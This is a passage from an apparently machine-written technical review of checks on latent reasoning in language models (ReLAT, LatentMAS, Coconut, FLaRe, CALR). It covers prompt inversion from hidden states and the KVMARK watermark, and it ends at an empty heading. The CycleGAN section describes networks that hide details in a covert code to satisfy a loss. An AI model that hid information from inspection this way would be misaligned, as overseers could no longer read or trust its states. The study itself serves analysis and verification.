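Yang and colleagues didn't test AIME, so nobody has repeated the single-model runs that ReLAT's largest gains are measured against. The baselines for Qwen3-4B on AIME and for the DeepSeek model don't appear in Zou and colleagues' paper, so Yuan and colleagues presumably ran them themselves. ReLAT gained 20.0 and 13.4 points over the single Qwen3-4B on the two AIME tests, and 10.0 points on each with the DeepSeek model. These are probably the cleaner comparisons, and they suggest that ReLAT helps under a 20,000-token limit.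 They don't show whether it helps by improving the latent state or by shortening the reasoning.

### Tokens and time

Yuan and colleagues present ReLAT as a more efficient alternative to revising answers in words. On AIME 2025, the self-criticism method Self-Refine scored 53.3% using 64,381 tokens per problem. ReLAT scored 63.3% using 10,280 tokens, 84% fewer. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS used fewer still, at 8,699.

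Token counts make ReLAT look cheaper than it is, because most of its extra work happens before it writes anything. Yuan and colleagues also measured time and memory for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024:

| Method | Seconds per problem | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 434 | 17,396 |
| Training on the question text only | 837 | 17,898 |
| ReLAT | 1,168 | 18,624 |

ReLAT needs only 7% more memory than ordinary inference but takes 2.7 times as long. In that time, the unmodified model could attempt the problem twice or write a chain of thought more than twice as long. The published scores seem to depend heavily on length, so the longer chain of thought might help more than ReLAT does. Yuan and colleagues don't compare methods that take equal time. They also don't report how long Self-Refine took, so the 84% reduction in tokens may not mean a similar reduction in time.

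### No measurements of fidelity

Yuan and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final answers and the resources used to produce them. They conclude that these results support using reconstruction as "a closed-loop mechanism for latent-state fidelity". But they don't report the reconstruction loss, so readers can't tell whether the latent states were poor before training or whether training improved them.

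The paper also doesn't report whether the model answered wrongly more often when it had rebuilt the question badly. ReLAT's rationale depends on this link, which should be easy to test because the method already computes a loss for every question. One could split the questions in half by their final loss per token and compare the accuracy of the two halves. If accuracy were the same in both, the loss would be of little use for detecting faulty latent states, even if training on it improved the answers.

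In the experiments on the number of latent vectors, four vectors gave lower accuracy than 16, and 32 gave no further improvement. Yuan and colleagues say that four are too few to hold all the conditions of a complex problem and lead to "suboptimal reconstruction". That may be right, but these experiments also measured only the accuracy of the answers.

Yuan and colleagues' one worked example, the phase-shift problem that both versions solve, doesn't show ReLAT restoring a lost condition either. The unmodified model makes several redundant checks, which they label as drift. But before those checks it had already rejected $-\pi$ because the answer must be positive, so the condition hadn't been lost. The example fits better with ReLAT shortening the reasoning than with it repairing the latent state.

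Yuan and colleagues suggest that future work combine ReLAT with answer checking, software tools or better ways of extracting a question's conditions. They also note that they tested only a few open models on standard benchmarks, and have yet to try larger models, other languages, long documents or interactive agents.

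## What recovering a question from hidden states does and does not show

A theorem shows that in a standard language model, the hidden state at the end of a prompt almost surely contains enough information to identify the entire prompt, whether or not the model uses that information correctly. This makes it hard to accept Yuan and colleagues' view that a failure to rebuild the question from the latent state is a sign that the state has lost information.

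### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

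for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. The bridge problem with 15-pound boxes and the same problem with 16-pound boxes must therefore end in different states, and the exact state determines which version the model read.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum length. The layers must compute real-analytic functions, a very smooth kind that includes the activation functions in all 18 model families Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

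The proof takes two prompts and measures the squared distance between their states as the weights vary:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw hits with probability zero. For example, if a model had a single weight $\theta$ and its states for two prompts were $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, the states would match only when $\theta$ was 0 or 1. So if one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different states, randomly drawn weights will also do so with probability 1.

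Nikolaou and colleagues construct by hand a setting of the weights that gives two different prompts different final states. They switch off the layers if the prompts differ in their last token or their length, so the final state is the last token's embedding plus a code for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, as with "15" and "16", they set one attention head to copy information from the first position where the prompts differ. Because the number of prompt pairs is finite, with probability one no two prompts have the same final state.

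During training, a gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region onto one of the thin sets, because the step is real-analytic and locally reversible almost everywhere.

Most developers train with optimisers such as AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the result to other smooth training methods that meet a mild technical condition. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, so rounding is a more practical concern. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no matching states. The later paper also found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With 4-bit activations, it found a modest number of matches, mostly in the deeper layers.

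Two states can differ without the difference affecting the output. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random Wikipedia passages and ended each with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", leaving off the last word. The next word was always "dog", yet no two final states matched, so each state still identified its passage even though the passage did not affect the prediction.

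### Rebuilding the exact text

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. In a standard language model, the state at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can work from left to right:

1. It runs the model on the text recovered so far, followed by a candidate token.
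2. It compares the resulting state with the observed one.
3. If they match, it keeps the token and moves to the next position. Otherwise it tries another candidate.

In the bridge problem, SipIt would recover everything before a box's weight, then test candidates for the weight itself. It would reject "16" because the resulting state didn't match, and eventually try "15", which would match. The method tolerates noise if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position.

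For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $V$, SipIt needs at most $T|V|$ attempts. It uses gradients to choose promising candidates. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while random guessing took more than an hour. It also recovered every test prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

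The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. SipIt needs the state at every position, so it suits a LatentMAS cache, which includes keys and values for the whole prompt, better than a few latent vectors.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method that shows more of the search. At each position, it starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and adjusts the vector until the model produces nearly the observed state. It then tests the nearest real tokens and chooses one. On 10-token prompts with GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustment steps and testing up to 10,000 candidates instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts,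 SipIt recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the slower method's best setting.

The slower method mostly failed on common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings have many close neighbours, and did better on names, technical terms and digits. This is encouraging for checking conditions, since confusing "the" with "a" in the bridge problem would not matter.

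Słowikowski and Majewski could also detect failed recoveries without knowing the original text, by running the model on the recovered tokens and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

This kind of inversion could catch a state computed from the wrong question. If a LatentMAS agent received a cache computed from the 16-pound version of the bridge problem, the recovered text would contain "16", and comparing it with the real question would show the mismatch. But if the planner read "15" correctly and then reasoned as if the boxes weighed 16 pounds, the text recovered from the cached prompt would still contain "15", and the comparison would not detect the error.

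### ReLAT's soft embeddings

The theorem is about hidden states, so it doesn't directly cover ReLAT's 16 soft embeddings. Each soft embedding is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the probabilities, so different prompts should almost surely give different probabilities. But averaging the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, can lose that difference. It reduces a list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, to a few thousand numbers, and different lists can have the same average. If the embedding of "16" lay exactly halfway between those of "15" and "17", an equal blend of "15" and "17" would give the same average as "16" alone.

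Such exact coincidences are unlikely with random weights. The averaging is also real-analytic, so a similar proof would probably work for soft embeddings, but neither paper gives one. The theorem compares prompts that go through the same weights. ReLAT trains its temporary weights separately on each question, so its prompts share weights only in the first round.

Rounding could matter more for soft embeddings than for hidden states. Suppose the model assigns 99.99% probability to "Okay" as the first word of its reply, whether the boxes weigh 15 or 16 pounds. The first soft embedding is then almost exactly the embedding of "Okay" in both cases, and any information about the boxes' weight comes from the remaining 0.01%. A common 16-bit number format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it could round the difference away. Later vectors might preserve more information about the weight.

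A high reconstruction loss therefore has at least two explanations. The state may have lost a condition, or it may contain the condition in a form the model can't read. Yuan and colleagues infer that the condition was lost, but a high loss is consistent with both explanations.

### A wrong state that leads back to the right question

Consider again the toy loop that adds a pound to the weight of each box:

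$$E(w)=w+1$$

This function is injective, so anyone who knows the rule can subtract one and recover the original weight. But if the next computation uses the number without undoing the rule, it divides 1,245 by 16 and answers 77, which is wrong even though the state passes a test of recoverability.

Training a decoder to rebuild the question wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, because the decoder could learn to subtract the extra pound. Yuan and colleagues already accept that a state can allow the question to be rebuilt without the reasoning being correct. The theorem makes this problem worse, because if the question is recoverable in principle from almost every state, sound or unsound, then that recoverability can't distinguish sound states from unsound ones.

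Coconut gives a real example of information that the model doesn't use. Its first continuous thought is the final hidden state after the question and the latent-mode marker, so the theorem applies fairly directly, and the thought should identify the question completely. But Jin and colleagues found that, late in training on ProsQA, replacing all of a GPT-2 Coconut model's thoughts rarely changed its answer.

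### Information that a reader can use

What matters for the answer is the information that the next computation can extract from the state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to define this. Claude Shannon's standard measure counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Their measure depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods available to a particular observer:

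$$\text{usable information in } X \text{ about } Y = U_{\mathcal V}(\text{without } X)-U_{\mathcal V}(\text{with } X)$$

$U_{\mathcal V}$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains when the observer uses the best available method, calculated once without seeing $X$ and once after seeing it.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the idea with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable again. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can therefore create usable information, even though it can't increase Shannon information about the original source.

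Suppose a box is equally likely to weigh 15 or 16 pounds, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the state stores the weight plus one. An observer who can subtract one recovers the full bit, but an observer who can only treat the stored number as the weight or ignore it recovers nothing.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a version of the measure for single examples, which can be negative. If a reader trained on accurate states sees 16 and gives the true weight of 15 a probability of only 0.1, it does worse than by guessing:

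$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.5}-\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}\approx 1-3.32=-2.32\ \text{bits}$$

The relevant test of a latent state is what the model can extract from it while producing the answer. ReLAT's loss measures what the model can extract with temporary weights tuned to rebuild that particular question. A low loss therefore does not show what the model could extract while solving the problem.

The answering computation also has access to the question, so a state can hold plenty of usable information and still add nothing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure that counts only the usable information one variable provides beyond another. Similarly, the cache-swapping tests on LatentMAS measured how much a problem's own cache helped a solver that already had the problem.

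### Dots on a white roof

Training a system to rebuild its input can also change how it stores information. CycleGAN, an image system from 2017, learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and maps into photographs. One network, $F$, turned a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turned the map back into a photograph. Part of the training loss penalised any difference between the original and the result:

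$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert$$

The developers hoped this loss would make the map represent the photograph's content. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the network satisfied the loss in another way. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid gray, but the rebuilt photograph had every dot in the right place.

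The network had encoded the dots in almost invisible variations across the map. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it did with much stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which affected the map's visible features more than the fine variations, did much less damage.

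A street map normally leaves out roof patterns, so an ordinary map does not contain enough information to reconstruct the exact photograph. The loss required details that a map does not normally show, so the two networks developed a private code to store them in the map. During training, $G$ also became more sensitive to small changes in the map, which made the code easier to use.

ReLAT has a similar structure because it trains the production and reading of the vectors together. It could encode "15" in a small change to a soft embedding that its rebuilding step can read but no other computation can use. The risk is probably smaller than for CycleGAN, which trained for 500 passes over about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, while ReLAT makes 16 small updates and then resets its weights. Yuan and colleagues didn't test for such a code. Adding slight noise to the vectors, as Chu and colleagues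 did to the maps, would be a simple first test.

### A sound state that fails the check

Yuan and colleagues also claim that a latent state is sound only if the question can be rebuilt from it. The state that holds only 1,245 and 15 is a counterexample. Those two numbers are enough for the last step of the bridge problem, but not to identify the question, because a 6,000-pound limit and a 4,755-pound truck would have led to the same numbers as a 5,000-pound limit and a 3,755-pound truck.

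Rebuilding the question and answering it place different demands on the state $E(Q)$:

$$\text{rebuilding: } Q=d(E(Q)),\qquad \text{answering: } a(Q)=g(E(Q))$$

Here $a(Q)$ is the correct answer, $d$ is a decoder, and $g$ is the remaining computation. If a decoder can rebuild $Q$, someone could in principle solve the problem from scratch, so a state that meets the first demand also meets the second. The reverse isn't true, because in the bridge problem $g$ only has to divide one number by the other, and a state can hold those two numbers without holding enough to rebuild $Q$.

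Even the first implication holds only if the observer has enough computing power. If $E(Q)$ is a copy of the question, $g$ has to do all the reasoning, and a small model may be unable to.

Judging by the theorem, a real hidden state would probably still contain traces of 5,000 and 3,755. In that sense recoverability may be necessary after all, but only because it is nearly automatic. If a practical decoder can't find those traces, the state fails the check even though it is exactly what the last step needs. Training the model to lower the reconstruction loss would then push it to restore numbers it no longer needs.

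### Better reconstruction, worse answers

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, measured how reconstruction relates to accuracy in FLaRe, a system that reconstructs the reasoning rather than the question. An autoencoder learns to compress written solutions, such as "9 × 2 = 18, 18 + 3 = 21", into a short series of vectors and to reconstruct the solutions from them. A second model then learns to produce these vectors for a new question by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. This second model also reads the question and the finished vectors and writes the answer.

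Ouali and colleagues trained many versions and recorded three figures for each. Reconstruction is the share of unseen written solutions that the autoencoder reproduces exactly. Direct accuracy is how often the model answers correctly from the vectors it generated. Decoded accuracy is how often the autoencoder expands those vectors into a written solution with the correct answer. The table shows results on GSM8K, in percent.

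| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vectors | 96.8 | 47.1 | 53.2 |
| 16 vectors | 98.6 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| 32 vectors | 99.4 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| 8 vectors, trained without added noise or errors | 99.8 | 43.8 | 49.4 |

Going from 8 to 32 vectors improved reconstruction by 2.6 points but cut direct accuracy almost in half. Across 66 autoencoders, reconstruction and decoded accuracy had a correlation of −0.12, so how well an autoencoder reproduced solutions barely predicted how useful its vectors would be.

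Ouali and colleagues explain that the more detail the vectors preserve, the more the model has to generate correctly for a new question. Without noise in training, the autoencoder also gives neighbouring vectors different meanings. A generated state that is slightly off may then keep the right plan but decode to the wrong numbers, such as 16 instead of 15.

An autoencoder that compressed solutions written in full sentences reproduced 43.8% of them and had a direct accuracy of 40.9%. One that compressed bare equations reproduced 99.1% of them and had a direct accuracy of 50.7%. Most published reconstruction scores are above 93%, so the weak correlation between reconstruction and accuracy mainly describes differences among good autoencoders.

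FLaRe's results bear indirectly on ReLAT, because FLaRe's difficulty is producing a detailed state, and ReLAT doesn't have to match a target state. But the results undermine the general assumption that a state which supports better reconstruction also supports better answers.

### Changing one number

Ouali and colleagues also ran a changed-condition test, which they call a twin test. One of their questions says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 9 × 2 + 3 = 21. In the twin question Ann is 8, so the answer is 19.

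They ran the model on the twin and saved its latent state, then ran the model on the original question, replacing its latent state with the saved one. An answer of 19 matches the inserted state, and 21 matches the text of the question. They built 824 such pairs from GSM8K. In each pair, the changed number appears once in the question and is used in only one step. Every step still gives a whole number, and neither the new number nor the new answer appears in the original solution.

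The experiment compared two versions of FLaRe with Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, which refines all its continuous thoughts together over several passes. All the methods used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For written reasoning, the inserted text was the correct solution to the twin question. The table's last column includes only pairs where the model answered both questions correctly without a swap. All figures are percentages.

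| Model | Keeps the original answer | Follows the inserted state | Neither | Follows, if both questions were right without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 0.2 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 19.8 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| PCCoT | 20.8 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| Coconut | 29.5 | 7.3 | 63.2 | 19.2 |

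The last column is the fairest comparison, because a model can reach the twin's answer from the inserted state only if that state leads to it. When FLaRe gave neither the original answer nor the twin's, it had almost always also got the twin wrong without an inserted state. By this measure, FLaRe relies heavily on its latent state, CODI and PCCoT rely on theirs about two thirds of the time, and Coconut mostly doesn't rely on its own.

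A mismatched-state test gave a consistent result. Giving the first-stage FLaRe model the state from an unrelated question cut its accuracy from 55.3% to 5.9%, a far larger effect than any found for LatentMAS on GSM8K. The second stage of training, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts, raised accuracy to 59.1% but made the model depend less on its state, since it still got 21.6% right with an unrelated one.

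A model that follows the twin isn't necessarily reasoning from the changed condition. FLaRe's autoencoder compresses the whole solution, including the final result, so the model could read 19 from the state without using Ann's age or the intermediate 16.

On the pairs where the change altered an intermediate result, Ouali and colleagues also tried to read the inserted states. They expanded FLaRe's states with the autoencoder and passed the other models' states through the output layer. They could read the twin's values in Coconut's thoughts in 44.7% of pairs, but Coconut's answer followed the twin in only 8.9%. For CODI, they could read the values in 24.8% of pairs, yet the answer followed the twin in 40.3%, mostly in pairs where they couldn't read the values. A check based only on decoded values would therefore accept many Coconut states that the answer doesn't follow and reject many CODI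 states that determine it.

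## What a check against the question requires

The table compares what the methods described so far do when they answer a new question. The column on use covers any experiment on whether the latent state affects the answer, including those by outside researchers.

| Method | Reference | What the check reads | Test of use | On failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCoT | The question, condition by condition | The written solution | None | The model revises its solution | About 1,800 tokens per question |
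| Coconut | None | Nothing | Several, with mixed results | Nothing | No check |
| Looped models that re-read the question | None (the question is only an input) | Nothing | Very little | Nothing | No check |
| Latent Thinking Optimization | Earlier trajectories that led to right answers | The whole trajectory | None | The method picks another trajectory | Several attempts per question |
| LatentMAS | None | Nothing | Two outside audits | Nothing | No check |
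| ReLAT | The question's text as a whole | 16 vectors that the answer doesn't use | None | No pass mark, always 16 updates | 1,168 seconds per AIME problem instead of 434 |

Of these methods, only RCoT compares individual conditions with the question, and it needs written reasoning to do so. None of them checks the latent state that produced the answer against the question.

### An unaltered cache can still be wrong

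*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) proposes a different kind of check for LatentMAS. The sending agent watermarks its cache with a secret pattern of small changes that only someone with the key can detect. A verifier looks for the pattern before the next agent reads the cache. If the key depends on a hash of the question (a short code computed from its text), a cache made for Lana's nickels should fail when submitted for the bridge problem. In the tests, all 500 caches reused from other questions passed when the key did not depend on the question, and only one passed when it did.

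This ties a cache to a question, but it tests the cache's integrity (whether anyone replaced or altered it after the sender produced it), not its fidelity to the question. If the planner's own latent steps turn 15-pound boxes into 16-pound boxes, the planner watermarks the faulty cache with the right key and the cache passes. Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that their method works on the numbers in the cache, not their meaning. An altered cache can also remain good enough to use. Accuracy on GSM8K was 93.0% when the watermarked caches were rounded to 8-bit integers and 92.4% without rounding.

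KVMARK is also a weaker integrity test than its reported 100% detection rate suggests, because "detection" under attack means the verifier still found the watermark. In one attack, noise added to the cached values cut accuracy from 92.4% to zero but lowered the watermark score only from 0.307 to 0.291. The verifier accepts any score above 0.01, so it would have accepted this cache. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, since the harmless rounding gave nearly the same score, 0.296. For a cache of just 14 positions, adding the watermark took about 224 milliseconds and verifying it took 154, and both times grow with the cache's length.

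### Seven requirements

The experiments in the earlier sections suggest what a check on fidelity would need to do.

1. Test the state that the later computation uses. ReLAT's loss describes vectors that the model discards, so a low loss says little about the reasoning behind the answer.
2. Score each condition separately. High confidence on common words can hide a lost number. A good state may also drop parts of the question that don't matter. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, give the example of a prompt that mentions when Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and then asks whether 13 is prime. A score for the whole text would penalise a state for leaving out *Hamlet*.
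3. Use a decoder that can't get the question by another route. It could otherwise copy "15" from the cached prompt in LatentMAS, from the encoded question in a re-read loop, from temporary weights trained on the question, or from a second mention of the same number.
4. Subtract what the decoder would guess without the state. A round number such as 5,000 is fairly easy to guess as a bridge's weight limit, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the state contains it.
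5. Measure misses and false alarms on planted errors. A reconstruction loss has no natural pass mark. Researchers can plant an error by computing a state from the bridge problem with 16-pound boxes and checking it against the version with 15-pound boxes.
6. Show that the answer uses the state. If the model takes its answer straight from the text, a faulty state may do no harm and a faithful one may do no good. Jin and colleagues found that the influence of Coconut's thoughts can fade during training, so this test has to use the finished model.
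7. Attach a defined response to a failure. Without one, the loop stays open however good the measurement is.

An error planted in the prompt, such as 16 in place of 15, may produce a different kind of latent state from an error the planner makes while reasoning. Tests should therefore introduce some errors partway through the reasoning.

It is hard to decide how powerful the decoder should be. Because a hidden state almost surely identifies its prompt, a strong enough decoder could recover "15" from a state that the model itself treats as 16. A weak decoder may find nothing in a perfectly good state. Seddik and Fard tested the weak end of this range by prompting the answering model to restate the question from its latent states. Their measure is

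$$r_X = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(X \mid Y,\varnothing)-\mathrm{CE}(X \mid Y,T)}{\mathrm{CE}(X \mid Y,\varnothing)-\mathrm{CE}(X \mid Y,X)}$$

where $X$ is the question, $Y$ is the model's written output, $T$ is the latent state, and $\varnothing$ means no state. CE is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that ReLAT uses. The measure is 0 if the state doesn't help at all and 1 if it helps as much as seeing the question.

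Seddik and Fard tested six methods, including CODI and Soft Thinking, which uses the same kind of blended embeddings as ReLAT. In all six, the latent states added almost no information about the question. This may be partly because the model also saw the output, which can reveal much of the question by itself. But the states gave the model little information about the output either, so Seddik and Fard conclude that it could recover only limited information about either one.

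A reasonable compromise might be to use the answering model as the decoder, with its weights frozen and a small adapter trained on other questions. Only tests on planted errors could show whether this decoder uses the same information from the latent state as the answering computation does.

### A score for each condition

For the question as a whole, the fourth requirement gives the score

$$S(E)=\log P(Q\mid E)-\log P(Q\mid \text{no state})$$

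where $Q$ is the question and $E$ is the latent state. The second term is what the decoder can guess. Yuan and colleagues already have a loss for each term, because their text-only control method predicts the question without a latent state. With the same weights in both losses, the score would be

$$S=\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReLAT}}$$

But they train separate temporary weights for the two methods, so subtracting their final losses would not give this score.

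To score a single condition $c$, we can blank it out everywhere it appears in the question and ask the decoder to fill it in. If $Q_{-c}$ is the question with the blank, the score in bits is

$$S_c(E)=\log_2 P(c\mid E,Q_{-c})-\log_2 P(c\mid Q_{-c})$$

A score of zero means the state doesn't help the decoder. The state makes the true condition more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

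The decoder may behave oddly when it has no state at all, much as zeroed caches gave misleading results in the LatentMAS tests by Cheng and colleagues. So we should also compute the score for states $E'$ from other questions, and look at the difference:

$$D_c = S_c(E)-\operatorname{mean}_{E'} S_c(E')$$

The no-state term cancels here, so $D_c$ doesn't depend on how the decoder handles a missing state.

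Now suppose a latent state for the bridge problem contains 16-pound boxes. All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Probability with no state | Probability with the state | $S_c$ (bits) | Average $S_c$ for mismatched states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge holds 5,000 pounds | 0.05 | 0.80 | +4.0 | −0.3 |
| The truck and driver weigh 3,755 pounds | 0.0002 | 0.40 | +11.0 | 0.0 |
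| Each box weighs 15 pounds | 0.04 | 0.01 | −2.0 | +0.3 |

The three scores add up to +13.0 bits, while the mismatched states average zero, so this state would easily pass a check on the total. The separate scores show that the weight of a box is wrong. We can also score the false value to find out what replaced the 15. If the state raises the probability of "16" from 0.03 to 0.85, "16" scores +4.8 bits.

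A score near zero is harder to interpret than a clearly negative one. A state that has finished the subtraction and holds only 1,245 and 15 might score about zero on the bridge's limit and the truck's weight, although nothing is wrong with it. A check that rejected only clearly negative scores would accept this state, but it would also miss conditions the model had overlooked, such as Mary's 18 new plants. One could look for overlooked conditions in the earliest latent states, before the model could have used the numbers and dropped them.

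The score also misses invented conditions that don't conflict with those in the question, such as a limit of 50 boxes per truck. To catch them, the decoder would have to write out every condition it finds in the state, and the check would then look for each one in the question, as RCoT does.

### Does the answer move from 83 to 77?

A changed-condition test shows whether the answer depends on what a decoder can read from the latent state, which the per-condition scores don't measure. Here the solver would get the question with 15-pound boxes and the latent state from the version with 16-pound boxes. If its answer changes from 83 to 77, the answer follows the inserted state. When Ouali and colleagues ran such a test, Coconut's answers rarely followed the inserted state, so an alarm about a Coconut state would be weak evidence about the answer.

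Even a consistent move to 77 is ambiguous, because the inserted state might already contain the finished answer. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *CALR*. Their method trains a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to reason in 32 latent vectors arranged in four blocks. To test a block, they swapped in the second block from another problem with the same final answer but a different first intermediate result.

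In the bridge problem, the second version could have a truck and driver weighing 3,672 pounds and boxes weighing 16 pounds each. That leaves 1,328 pounds for boxes, and 1,328 / 16 is again 83. If we insert the 1,328 into the original problem, the model should then compute 1,328 / 15, which gives 88 whole boxes. A model that copied the finished answer would still output 83, so an answer of 88 would show that it had used the intermediate result.

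Wei and colleagues ran this test on two sets of 120 problems. When the model recomputed the third and fourth blocks after the swap, 75% and 80% of the answers matched the prediction. When they replaced the second block only in the input to the final answering step and kept the original third and fourth blocks, 0.8% matched. The same latent block can therefore seem decisive or irrelevant depending on where experimenters replace it. To test whether the model uses a latent state, they have to replace it at the point where the next computation reads it.

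This procedure would also help plant errors. Inserting a wrong intermediate result and letting the model continue produces an error partway through the reasoning, even though the model read the question correctly.

### What fidelity leaves out

CALR's training has two main parts, which correspond to two requirements that Wei and colleagues set for latent reasoning. In the first part, a frozen reader has to produce the answer from the latent vectors without being given the question. This corresponds to latent reliance, which means that the answer depends on the latent vectors. In the second, a frozen text-recognition model has to turn the same vectors into the written solution. This corresponds to reasoning capability, which means that the vectors decode into a valid solution to the current problem.

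The table compares CALR with two earlier systems, RoT and DLR-SFT, which also learn latent states from images of written solutions. RoT uses continuous vectors, and DLR-SFT uses codes from a fixed list. The first four numeric columns show accuracy on the same 300 GSM8K problems. The last two show how many of the arithmetic steps in a reference solution appear in the decoded states, first using the solution to the problem the states came from and then using the solution to a different problem. All values are percentages.

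| System | Own state | Another problem's state | State removed | Question removed | Steps found, own problem | Steps found, other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43.0 | 42.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| DLR-SFT | 53.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 53 | 13 |
| CALR | 64.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 74 | 7 |

RoT fails without its latent state but does as well with a state from another problem as with its own. Wei and colleagues define reliance by whether removing the state changes the answer, so RoT meets their requirement even though the content of its state hardly matters. A fidelity check needs a stricter definition, one that requires the answer to depend on what the state contains. DLR-SFT's states contain many of the right steps, but its answers barely depend on them. It could therefore pass a check on every condition, and the result would have almost no bearing on the answer.

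CALR does well on both counts. A version whose final answering step has no access to the question still solved 62.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.8% for the version with access. Withholding the question from that step ensures that the answer depends on the state, but it also removes a safeguard. If the state contains 16-pound boxes and the question says 15, the answering step can't use the text to correct the error.

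A latent state can preserve every condition in the question and still contain no solution, so fidelity doesn't guarantee reasoning capability. Measuring reasoning capability can't replace a check against the question either, because Wei and colleagues judge decoded solutions against reference solutions, which nobody has for a new question. Their decoder could still be useful for new questions, because it turns latent vectors into text without taking the question as input, and a method like RCoT could then compare that text with the question's conditions. The decoding would need to improve first, since it misses about a quarter of the reference steps even on familiar types of problem.

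### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system produces 1,000 latent states, 50 of which are faulty, and a check flags 90% of the faulty states and 10% of the sound ones. The check raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. It also misses 5 faulty states.

In general, if a fraction $p$ of states are faulty, the check catches a fraction $s$ of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the rest, then

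$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

The figures in this example are made up, and none of the studies discussed here measured how often latent states lose a condition. If only 10 of the 1,000 states were faulty, the same check would raise 108 alarms, of which 9 would be correct. With 50 faulty states, reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would make about 83% of the alarms correct.

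Scoring conditions separately makes false alarms more likely. If each of three conditions has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a sound state has a $1-0.9^3$, or 27%, chance of triggering at least one. To keep the overall rate at 10%, each condition would need a rate of about 3.5%, or about 1% if the question had ten conditions.

Whether the check helps also depends on what happens after an alarm. Assume for simplicity that faulty states always lead to wrong answers and sound ones to right answers. Suppose a second attempt corrects 60% of the 45 faulty cases but gets 20% of the 95 sound cases wrong. The system then gains 27 right answers and loses 19, for a net gain of 8. If the second attempt gets more than about 28% of the sound cases wrong, the system does worse than with no check.

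### Responding to a failed check

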